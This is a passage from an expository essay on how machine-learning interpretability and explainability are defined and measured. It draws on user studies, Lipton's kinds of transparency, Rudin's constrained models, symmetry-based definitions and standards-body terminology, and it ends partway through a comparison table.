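People guessed the predictions of the clear two-input model most accurately, so it was the most interpretable of the four models by the prediction criterion. The clear model with eight inputs was harder to predict than even the black boxes. This suggests that showing people how a model works can confuse them if there is too much to take in.

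Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, the researchers found no significant difference between how far people's estimates were from the predictions of the clear two-input model and how far they were from those of the eight-input black box. People with any of the models made better estimates than people without one, but on average they would have done even better by copying the model's prediction.

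The last two apartments tested whether people noticed the models' mistakes. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people with a black box. They also made worse estimates than people with a black box for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, where the group without a model did best.

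The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices at a tenth of the originals, in case New York prices had confused people, and the results were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

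Someone who changes an estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The clear two-input model and the black box with eight inputs again did not differ significantly. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting mistakes.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from an apartment's odd features, and that making an estimate beforehand had helped people notice them. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people with a clear model again corrected its mistakes less than people with a black box. The warning essentially eliminated this difference. This fits the information overload explanation but does not prove it, since the warning also told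 people exactly where to look.

These experiments show that a good score on prediction does not guarantee the other benefits people expect from interpretability. They are weaker evidence about understanding. Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world, and correcting the model's prices required knowledge of housing as well as of the model. A participant could understand that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom without realising that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. The participants were also lay people working online on a single task, so loan officers or doctors might behave differently.

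Other experiments have had mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and others with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendations, even wrong ones. The same review cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. The kind of explanation also matters. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on the applicant's features. People may find counterfactual explanations hard to follow even though they suit the contrastive questions people ask.

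### Explanations in ordinary language

Language models can explain their answers in prose, which looks easier to understand than a list of weights. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answer to a variation on each question. When the volunteers also saw the model's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a very small gain for a study of this size. The explanations helped most when they included a criterion that also applied to the new question. Some were misleading, such as one in which GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant wrongly inferred from it that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

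Hong and Roth also ran the test with language models in place of the volunteers. On a larger set of questions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions the volunteers answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A researcher who tested only language models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

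*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested people's understanding of causes more directly. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers removed single sentences from this text and checked whether the model then wrote a later sentence differently. Eighty people with university degrees tried to pick which of four earlier sentences had caused the change when removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither spending longer on a question nor being familiar with such texts made a significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time.

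One of the texts is about a runner who does 60-metre sprints, and participants had to explain the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence gives the same figure, but removing it made no difference. Removing the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made the model write something else at that point.

This result depends on a but-for test, which misses causes that have a backup. The runner's distance was also in the original question, so the model could still find it there after the researchers removed the sentence that repeated it. A participant who chose that sentence may have identified a redundant cause, not an irrelevant one. Still, participants were asked which removal would change the text, and they could barely tell.

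### Feeling sure

Explanations often raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth's volunteers rated their confidence at 3.21 out of 5 without explanations and 4.38 with them, but were right only two percentage points more often.

Psychologists have long known of a similar effect outside AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises work by Rozenblit and Keil on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they know how a bicycle or a zip works until asked to explain it in detail. It also describes an experiment by Chromik and others on an AI system that came with explanations. Users felt they understood the system but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

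For this reason the philosopher Carl Hempel was wary of tying explanation to understanding. He noted that an answer can satisfy the person who asked and still be inadequate for science. De Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. An applicant may find a letter about their debts convincing even though the lender's formula does not use debt. Another applicant may follow the formula correctly and still feel unsure.

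A questionnaire that asks people how well they understood a model therefore cannot measure interpretability in Miller's sense. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased people's perceived understanding of an AI's decisions and their perceived trust in it. Without a test of what they understood, we can't tell whether their understanding improved or they only felt that it did. Stated confidence also doesn't reliably predict behaviour. In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people said they were slightly more confident in the clear two-input model than in the black box with eight inputs, but they did not follow it more closely.

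### Whose understanding counts

The apartment experiments also show that the usefulness of visible weights depends on the observer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the weights to design the apartment with three bathrooms, which they could tell the model would overprice. Seeing the same weights made lay participants less likely to correct the error.

The people who deal with the lender's model also differ in what they need to know and how much time they have. A developer needs to know how changing a weight would alter the decisions. An auditor, who may have days, needs to understand the model as a whole to tell whether it disadvantages a group of applicants. A loan officer has a few minutes to spot a case that the formula handles badly. The applicant needs to understand one decision well enough to know why the lender refused and what to change.

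In a 2017 conference tutorial, Been Kim demonstrated that a person can trace a single decision through a model without understanding its overall logic. The audience followed decision trees from question to question and clapped or stomped according to the result. The last tree was very large, and Kim then asked what its overall logic was. Kim concluded that interpretability means knowing enough for the task at hand, not understanding every detail of a model.

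One model can therefore have several degrees of interpretability at once, even for the same person. Wilkenfeld similarly points out that someone may understand logic well enough to pass a course but not to lead a university's logic programme. Combining these degrees into a single score would require deciding how much each observer and task should count. It would be more informative for the lender to report, for example, that nine out of ten officers correctly predicted the decision on unfamiliar files within a minute, and that six out of ten refused applicants could name a change that would have led to approval.

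## Models that people can follow without an explanation

Researchers usually consider linear models and decision trees inherently interpretable, but not neural networks. Zachary Lipton rejects this division in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He argues that "interpretability" covers several ideas, so a model can be interpretable in one sense and not in another. He also argues that a large linear model or decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

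Lipton noticed that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He divided its possible meanings into transparency, which is understanding how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which is getting useful information from a trained model without necessarily understanding how it works. People are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, because they can give reasons for a decision but nobody can trace the brain processes that produced it. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the procedure that trained it.

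### The whole model

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. Lipton adds that a large model can require little work, because a decision tree may contain a vast number of questions but use only a few for any one decision. The table compares the lender's formula with three other models. The compact neural network takes income and missed payments as inputs and has three units in its middle layer. The lender approves anyone for whom the network's output is above zero.

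| Model | Size of the whole model | Steps for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loan formula | 3 numbers | 4 |
| Linear model with 10,000 features | 10,001 numbers | 20,000 |
| Decision tree of depth 20 | up to 1,048,575 questions and 1,048,576 leaves (end points) | 20 |
| Compact neural network | 13 numbers | 22 |

At five seconds a step, a person needs 20 seconds to work through the loan formula, just under two minutes for the neural network and nearly 28 hours for the linear model. Following one decision of the tree also takes less than two minutes, but reading all its questions at that pace would take two months without a break. A loan officer could trace any one refusal without grasping the tree's overall logic, as in Been Kim's demonstration.

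What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but Lipton thinks the limits of human thought keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. Few people would accept 28 hours. He denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are inherently interpretable, because any of them can grow too large to follow. The full tree is also far more complex than the compact network by decision complexity, a measure from *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) that counts a tree's nodes (its questions and leaves) and a neural network's connections. The tree has 2,097,151 nodes and the network has nine connections. The measure is crude, since answering a question about income is easier than multiplying by a weight, but the difference here is so large that this hardly matters.

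### The parts

Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The loan formula is decomposable because anyone can understand what a missed payment is and that each one subtracts three points. A linear model with 10,000 features may be decomposable too. Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning – A Brief History, State-of-the-Art and Challenges*, point out that people can interpret its weights one at a time without understanding the entire model, though they think this stops working well with hundreds of features and complex interactions. The deep tree is decomposable if it splits on inputs like income, but not if it splits on whether "feature 4,817" exceeds 0.3.

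The compact neural network is easy to calculate but probably fails this test. One of its middle units might compute

max(0, 1.4 × income − 0.6 × missed payments − 2.1)

For the refused applicant, with an income of 4 and two missed payments, this gives 2.3. The arithmetic is simple, but the quantity has no everyday name.

Even a weight on a familiar feature can mislead. Lipton's example is a model that predicts the risk of flu, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose 80 of 100 older people and 20 of 100 younger people have had the vaccine, and they catch flu at these rates:

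| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 16 of 80 (20%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Younger | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 17 of 100 (17%) | 13 of 100 (13%) |

A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +0.04, because the vaccinated group has more flu. If the model also includes age, the weight becomes −0.05. Both weights correctly describe the data. The first is positive because older people are more likely both to have the vaccine and to catch flu, while the second compares people of the same age. Someone who reads the weight as the effect of the vaccine will reach opposite conclusions from the two models.

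A linear model can also mislead when the real relationship is not linear. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a test on mortality data in which the outcome should have depended only on age and body mass index. Even when the relationship was only moderately non-linear, the linear model began to use irrelevant features, which compensated for its poor fit. A model made of many small trees was then preferable, even where the linear model was equally accurate. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, go further and recommend that researchers treat simple and complex models alike when explaining them.

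Lipton sees a trade-off between using a simple model and using inputs that people can understand. Deep neural networks can usually work with raw inputs, such as a patient's recorded measurements. To predict comparably well, a linear model often needs features that experts have reworked so heavily that they no longer mean much to a reader. Lipton reports a case with clinical data in which linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only with such features.

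### The training procedure

Algorithmic transparency means understanding the procedure that produced the model. One can prove that training a linear regression on enough data leads to a single best set of weights, even if nobody has collected the data yet. But if the lender fits 10,000 weights to the records of 5,000 borrowers, infinitely many sets of weights will fit equally well unless the lender adds a rule for choosing among them. The loan formula has algorithmic transparency if a computer fitted it by regression, but if a manager made it up, there was no training to understand.

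Decision trees are harder to follow than their reputation suggests. According to Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Since the 1980s, most programs have instead picked one question at a time from the top down and then trimmed the tree, without going back to correct bad early choices. On one standard dataset, one such program, CART, produced a 16-leaf tree that classified 69% of new cases correctly. A newer program that searches for the best balance of size and accuracy found a nine-leaf tree that classified 73% correctly. Someone with only the larger tree can't tell how much of its complexity is necessary.

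Lipton argues that deep neural networks lack algorithmic transparency because nobody can guarantee that their training will succeed on a new problem. Small networks have a similar problem, since training can produce different weights depending on the random numbers it starts from. The compact network is therefore simulatable but lacks the other two forms of transparency, while the large linear model can have both of those without being simulatable. Lipton concludes that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should first define the term.

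### Constraints that suit the domain

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. The definition does not depend on whether the model is a tree, a formula or a neural network. In their general scheme, a computer searches for the model that makes this quantity as small as possible:

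average loss + C × interpretability penalty

The loss measures the model's errors, and C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a lower penalty. The designer can also rule out some models entirely.

Scoring tables, which doctors use to assess patients without a computer, show how this works. The penalty is the number of features in the table, and every weight must be a whole number from −10 to 10. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions and C is 0.01, another feature is worth including only if it corrects more than one case in a hundred. Rudin and colleagues give this example, in which a patient who scores more than 1 may need a test for sleep apnoea:

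| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she screens positive. Without hypertension she would score −2. The table covers only 24 kinds of patient, so a doctor could check them all in an afternoon. With weights such as 53.2 and −61.8, the model would still be linear and have the same five features, but people would find it much harder to work out how changing a feature would affect the result. Rounding an ordinary linear model's weights to whole numbers is not a reliable shortcut, because weights of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25 all become zero, even if those features together matter a great deal.

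Different domains need different constraints. Using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier interpretable, so Rudin and colleagues prefer networks that compare parts of an image with known examples. Even for tabular data, the smallest model is not always the best. For loan decisions, they suggest combining several small models, such as one for length of credit and one for history of default, because people tend to resist very simple accounts of complicated matters. They acknowledge that a model may satisfy its constraints and still not be interpretable enough to use, and advise domain experts to compare several models and revise the constraints.

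Lipton warns against giving up accuracy for transparency without good reason. Rudin and colleagues, who favour interpretable models over explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions, argue that this sacrifice is often unnecessary. Many models may predict an outcome almost equally well, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one is interpretable. Their main example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 variables, yet seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses only a couple. The argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful features like these and weaker for text, where a single word is often uninformative by itself.

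### Definitions based on symmetry

A symmetry is a change that leaves something the same. For example, replacing *x* with −*x* leaves the absolute value |*x*| unchanged. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that definitions such as Miller's do not tell anyone how to test a model or build one. They call a model interpretable, relative to a particular user, if it satisfies four symmetries:

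1. The user can predict the model's outputs.
2. The model keeps only the information in the input that its task requires.
3. The model's variables mean the same to the model as to the user.
4. The model belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about.

Their condition on prediction is that two routes must give the same answer for every input. One route runs the model and translates its output into the user's terms. The other translates the input first and lets the user predict. The condition fails for the loan officer who thinks each missed payment lowers the score by two points instead of three. For the refused applicant, the officer calculates 8 − 4 = 4 and correctly predicts a refusal. But for someone with an income of 4.5 and two missed payments, the officer calculates 9 − 4 = 5 and expects an approval, when the real score is 3.

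Checking every input is usually impossible, since there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 × 10 pixels. Correct predictions also do not prove understanding. The other symmetries are meant to solve these two problems.

A longer paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), starts from a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time, and derives three symmetries that engineers can build into a model or measure. They are easy to try on the lender's formula:

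- Any change that increases a concept for the user must increase it for the model. Suppose the lender's software counts a payment as missed if it is a day late, while the applicant counts only payments that never arrived. If a late payment had never arrived at all, the applicant's count would rise and the software's would not, so this symmetry would fail.
- A change that leaves all the concepts alone must leave the output alone. The formula passes, because an applicant's name or hair colour has no effect on the score.
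- The output must depend on the concepts in a way the user can handle. For a user who can reason about linear functions, the test is that the score halfway between two cases equals the average of their scores. With two missed payments, incomes of 3 and 5 give scores of 0 and 4, and an income of 4 gives 2, as it should.

The purpose is to let users learn from a model, control it, simulate its outputs, check its decisions and find out why it failed. The paper does not attribute any of the three symmetries to linear regression or decision trees in general, because these methods assume that their inputs are concepts the user shares, which is reasonable for income but seldom for pixels.

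Barbiero and colleagues also built small language models to their specification and trained them on simple stories with 623 concepts. When a model predicted each word from the concepts alone, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a second pathway for information that the concepts miss closed most of the gap. In the best version, people can switch this pathway off to recover the purely concept-based model, and the researchers conclude that interpretability need not reduce performance. However, the model performs well only with the pathway on, and users can then follow only part of how it makes a prediction. A change that leaves every concept the same can still alter the prediction, which violates the second symmetry.

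A definition based on the user's concepts may also miss anything the user has no words for. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that people risk projecting human concepts onto a model's unfamiliar internal structure and may need new words to describe it.

### A property of the model or a relation to a person

Under the symmetry definitions, interpretability still depends on the user, who in *The Standard Interpretable Model* may be an expert, a group of people or another AI. Once someone has specified what this user knows and can handle, they can determine mathematically how interpretable a model is, without a user study. An earlier paper, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), shows how much this specification matters. It required only that the user's inferences match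 the model's, and accepted that any function is then interpretable in principle. For a network with a billion parameters, the matching user could be someone able to run an identical network in their head.

The attraction of a property that belongs to the model alone is that it would be the same for everyone, and a lender could check it without recruiting anyone. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, come closest to this. They rank classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer three questions:

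| Question | Tree-like models | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse this decision? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees this decision? | hard | easy | harder still |
| Of all inputs that share certain features, how many get a "yes"? | easy | hard | hard |

A task is "easy" if the time a computer needs for it grows moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" if, under standard assumptions, that time grows much faster in the worst case. Neural networks are never easier to explain than linear models or trees, which supports the usual view of them, but neither linear models nor trees are easier overall. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) complicated this ranking by showing that a computer can efficiently explain a combination of a few trees, but not a combination of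 a few linear models.

These results describe how difficulty grows across a class of models, so they reveal little about a particular small model. A computer can answer all three questions about the compact network almost instantly if incomes and missed payments come in a few hundred combinations. What is easy for a computer may also not be easy for people. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) found that, for trees and neural networks, the smallest sufficient set of features is easier to compute for the whole model than for a single decision. People following the tree of depth 20 would find a single decision far easier to understand than the whole model.

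A familiar argument for treating interpretability as a relation between a model and an observer is that observers differ. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds. No weighted sum with a threshold gives that pattern, so a student who can think only in weighted sums cannot reproduce the model, while a researcher who knows more kinds of function can reproduce the same model.

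The relational view is more convincing. People may propose few features, whole-number weights or quick answers to certain questions as the relevant property, but they call it interpretability because it helps somebody understand. Barceló and colleagues present their notion as a formal counterpart to a subjective one, and do not claim that it is the right one. A relation can still be a matter of fact. Whether a shelf two metres high is within reach depends on the person, but anyone can measure both the shelf and the person.

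Measuring what a person can follow is the difficult part. A user who is assumed to be able to reason about linear functions of eight quantities could follow the apartment-price model with eight visible weights, but the real participants predicted its output less accurately than that of the black boxes.

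## How the literature separates interpretability from explainability

Miller and Molnar use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Many other authors distinguish the two, but in different and sometimes opposite ways. A neural network with an attribution tool is explainable but not interpretable in one scheme, and the reverse in another. Most of these conflicts disappear once a reader replaces each word with its author's definition, though a few are disagreements about facts.

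Authors who distinguish the two terms do not always keep them separate. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) call a model interpretable if people can see how it works from its structure, and explainable if it can describe the basis of its decisions, for instance in logical rules. They then say they will use the terms "loosely and interchangeably", as much of the literature does. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, finds no broadly agreed definitions and warns that the chapter's own conventions may contradict other work.

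### Built in or added afterwards

One way to separate the terms is by the source of a person's understanding. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls a model interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand its decision process "simply and only by considering the predictor in itself". Explainability refers to methods that create explanations by presenting information that would otherwise stay hidden. The lender's formula is interpretable in this sense. If the lender replaced it with a large neural network and ran an attribution tool on each decision, the model would be a black box, though its decisions would come with explanations.

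Leblanc argues that the two complement each other, because even a model that people can read leaves much unexplained. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet, for example, look very different when plotted but have almost the same regression line, so someone who sees only the line can't tell which data produced it. Likewise, the lender's formula doesn't show which past borrowers most influenced its weights, but a separate method could. An interpretable model also lets people check explanations. If a tool reports that two missed payments took six points off the score, anyone with the formula can confirm it, whereas with a black box they can only compare the report with other explanations.

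Leblanc also claims that explanations are necessarily wrong because they simplify. This is true of a simple model that imitates a complex one, but not of the statement that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval, which is exactly right even though it leaves out most of the formula. The claim depends on an ambiguity that Mittelstadt points out. AI researchers often call the simpler imitation an "explanation", while philosophers use the word for a statement of a thing's causes. Mittelstadt regards the imitation as a tool that people can use to derive such statements.

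In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction in different terms. They call interpretability a "passive characteristic", the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability an "active characteristic", any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions. Their final definition of explainability adds the audience. It refers to the details and reasons a model gives a certain audience to make its functioning "clear or easy to understand".

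This scheme is hard to apply consistently. Shortly after calling interpretability passive, the survey defines it as the ability to explain something, or to give its meaning, in words people understand, which sounds active. The loan formula takes no action to clarify anything, so on a strict reading it is not explainable until somebody adds an explanation, although it needs one less than almost any other model. Neural networks seldom produce their own explanations either, and a separate program usually does it.

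### Simple or complete

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) judge explanations by their interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it describes a system's internals simply enough for people to understand, in words that mean something to them. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and it becomes more complete as it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Explainability requires both interpretability and completeness, including the capacity to answer relevant questions and be audited, so a model can be interpretable without being explainable.

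The sentence "missed payments lowered your score" is simple but incomplete. An applicant can infer from it that fewer missed payments would help, but not whether one fewer would be enough. The formula is both simple and complete. For a neural network, a list of every parameter and operation would be a complete explanation, but nobody could use it. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of ResNet, an image classifier that has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations per image. At five seconds an operation, a person would need almost 1,600 years to work through one classification.

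Because the two standards conflict, Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging a method across its explanations, from the simplest to the most complete. They think it is unethical to use a simplified description to win people's trust if those people can't understand the description's limitations.

*The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) also treats explainability as more demanding than interpretability. In the paper's usage, explainability requires showing users how a model's parameters contribute to its decisions and what those parameters represent. An attribution list would not be enough, since it covers only the inputs. Leblanc's usage is much less demanding, because even a rough account of a black box counts as explainability.

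### Structure or subject matter

In their review for physicists, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. They define explainability as the ability to connect that interpretation with existing knowledge of the subject.

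Their example is Newton's law of gravitation, which is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or is 1, because the law's structure is the same. Reversing the signs of both weights in the lender's formula shows the difference more clearly. The score would become 3 × missed payments − 2 × income, which is just as easy to calculate, so the formula would still be interpretable. It would not be explainable, though, because it would reward people for missing payments and penalise them for earning more, which nobody could connect with what lenders know about repayment.

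Gambhir and colleagues say that simple linear models, shallow decision trees and classical physics can be both interpretable and explainable. A convolutional layer, the part of an image network that detects local patterns, may be interpretable but not explainable, because researchers can display the patterns but often can't relate them to physical quantities. Proprietary large language models are neither, since users have no access to their workings. That reason doesn't apply to language models whose weights anyone can download.

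Gambhir and colleagues also hold that no model is explainable without being interpretable, because people must identify something in a model before they can connect it with other knowledge. A neural network that imitates a slow physics simulation is a difficult case. Nobody can follow its internal calculations, but physicists can test how it responds under various conditions and learn where it is reliable. Gambhir and colleagues count this as a degree of interpretability. Because that threshold is so low, their claim follows from the definitions, and we learn little about actual models from it.

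### Deriving meaning or conveying it

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines interpretability as how far an observer can work out what something means, whether an event, a model or another person's account. Explainability, for Zhong, is the ability to put together and convey an account meant to help someone understand an outcome. The account should include reasons or causes when there is evidence for them. Zhong takes the distinction from research on knowledge management, which separates "sense-reading" (working out what information means) from "sense-giving" (conveying a meaning to others).

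In a single loan decision, an analyst interprets the model and writes a letter explaining the result, and the applicant then interprets the letter. Zhong therefore gives separate definitions for the interpretability of data, of a model and of an explanation, for the explainability of a result, and for post-hoc interpretability. These can fail independently. The analyst may understand the weights but not know whether a payment that arrived one day late counts as missed, or may understand everything and write a letter that the applicant can't follow.

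Zhong also applies the scheme to two popular attribution methods. LIME makes small changes to an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. SHAP measures each feature's contribution against a background population by trying many combinations of features. In both cases, running the program only collects evidence. Explaining begins when someone selects from that evidence and presents it to a particular audience, and whether the audience understands it is a separate question. Under these definitions, an account can count as an explanation even if it misdescribes the model.

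### Explainable but hard to understand

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complex they are. They think AI researchers have reinvented a concept that philosophers of science had studied for decades, and they apply four standard accounts of explanation:

- **Deductive-nomological:** the event follows logically from a law and some facts. A steel ball rolls across a table because someone has brought a magnet close and magnetic fields attract ferrous metals.
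- **Inductive-statistical:** a statistical law makes the event more probable. A patient's mutated *BRCA1* gene explains her breast cancer because the mutation raises the risk.
- **Causal-mechanical:** the explanation cites the processes and interactions that led to the event. Noise cancellation works because two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, interfere.
- **New mechanist:** the explanation identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon, as when biologists describe how ribosomes and other molecules build a protein.

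Their test case is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images. In tests, its classifications matched expert assessments 77% of the time across the four categories, and 87% of the time when it only had to distinguish dense from non-dense tissue.

All four accounts apply to this network. A deductive explanation of one classification lists the network's structure, all its weights, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The classification follows logically from these. A statistical explanation uses the training procedure and data to show why the network's outputs are likely to be accurate. A causal explanation traces signals through the layers, and a mechanist explanation describes what the nodes and layers do.

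Erasmus and colleagues then argue that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is, whether it is a deduction from ten million premises or a mechanism with many parts. Complexity does reduce understanding, which depends partly on the person receiving the explanation. They conclude that the so-called trade-off between accuracy and explainability, where it exists, is between accuracy and understandability.

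This leaves a different role for interpretation, which they define as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". The result is a second explanation, and interpretability is the ability to provide one. Suppose the lender's software records each refusal in terms of *x*₁ and *x*₂. Erasmus and colleagues distinguish several ways to improve on this record:

- A **total** interpretation changes every part of the explanation, for example by replacing *x*₁ and *x*₂ with "income" and "missed payments" throughout. A **partial** one explains the same outcome in a new way.
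- A **local** interpretation covers only some of the original cases, while a **global** one covers them all. For applicants who have missed two payments, the formula shortens to 2 × income − 6.
- An **approximative** interpretation uses a simpler model with similar outputs, such as "approve anyone with a clean record". An **isomorphic** one keeps the behaviour the same but puts it in a more familiar form, as when the lender rewrites its formula as a decision tree.

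A method can be both local and approximative, as LIME is. But interpretation doesn't always succeed. A decision tree can imitate a neural network as closely as desired, but for useful networks the tree tends to become very large. Limiting its size makes it easier to understand but less accurate.

The strongest objection comes from pragmatic theories of explanation, which hold that an explanation must suit its audience and succeeds only if it provides understanding. A patient given a printout of a model's several million weights would be unlikely to think the hospital had explained anything. People who call for explainable AI usually want more than the weights, too.

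Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can already choose whichever of the four accounts suits their purpose, without making the audience part of what an explanation is. They add that pragmatists accept the basic structure, in which some statements explain another, and only attach further conditions, so they could adapt the theory of interpretation. Their main reply is that separating explanation from understanding shows where complexity causes problems. On most recent theories, including Strevens's, understanding something requires having an explanation of it and meeting a further condition that depends on the person. It doesn't follow that having an explanation requires understanding, and students often learn to explain things before they understand them.

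The reply shows that the distinction is coherent and useful, but it doesn't refute the pragmatists, who can require understanding on other grounds. Both sides agree that the printout logically determines the classification and that the patient can't understand it, but they disagree about whether to call the printout an explanation. The practical drawback of the view is that a lender who promised an "explainable" network could keep the promise by handing over the weights. Erasmus and colleagues accept this and recommend demanding interpretability in their sense instead.

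### What official bodies say

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued standard 22989 to establish common terminology for AI (ISO/IEC, 2022). It defines a system as explainable if it can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in a form that people understand. Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* and ITI (2022), a paper from a technology industry association, both give this definition. ITI adds that explainability is meant to answer why a system made a decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one.

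A later technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), shifts the emphasis from the system to its audience by defining explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A note adds that methods may help people form their own interpretations and need not produce explanations. The loan formula fits this definition better than the earlier one, because people can understand the reasons for a refusal by reading the formula, even if the software reports nothing. The specification acknowledges that the field's terminology is inconsistent and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term to help people comply with rules that use any of the competing terms.

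A draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025 also defines intrinsic interpretability. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its structure or content represents its decision process in an intelligible form, which is usually not the case for a model with millions of parameters. The draft defines "explanation" broadly, as an expression of either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision. Under this definition, the loan officer's remark about debt is an explanation if large debts are reason enough to refuse a loan, whereas Miller counts it only as a justification.

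The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the words differently again. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its intended purpose. Explainability is about how the system made a decision, and interpretability is about why it made that decision and what the decision means for people. For the refused applicant, the calculation 8 − 6 = 2 is how the system decided. The reason might be that the lender considers two missed payments too great a risk at that income. NIST is revising the framework.

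### The schemes compared

The table applies these definitions to three systems that make loan decisions. The first is a public formula. The second is a neural network that is too large to follow, but a tool lists how much each input contributed to its score. The third is a large language model that runs on its developer's servers and writes out reasons for its decisions. Gambhir and colleagues themselves classify simple linear models and proprietary language models. Most of the other verdicts apply the definitions to new cases, so the definitions' authors might disagree with them.

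| Scheme | Loan formula | Network with attribution tool | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller: synonyms | both | both, as far as the list shows the cause | both, as far as its stated reasons show the cause |
| Leblanc: built in or added | interpretable | explained, not interpretable | not interpretable; explained if its reasons reflect its decision process |
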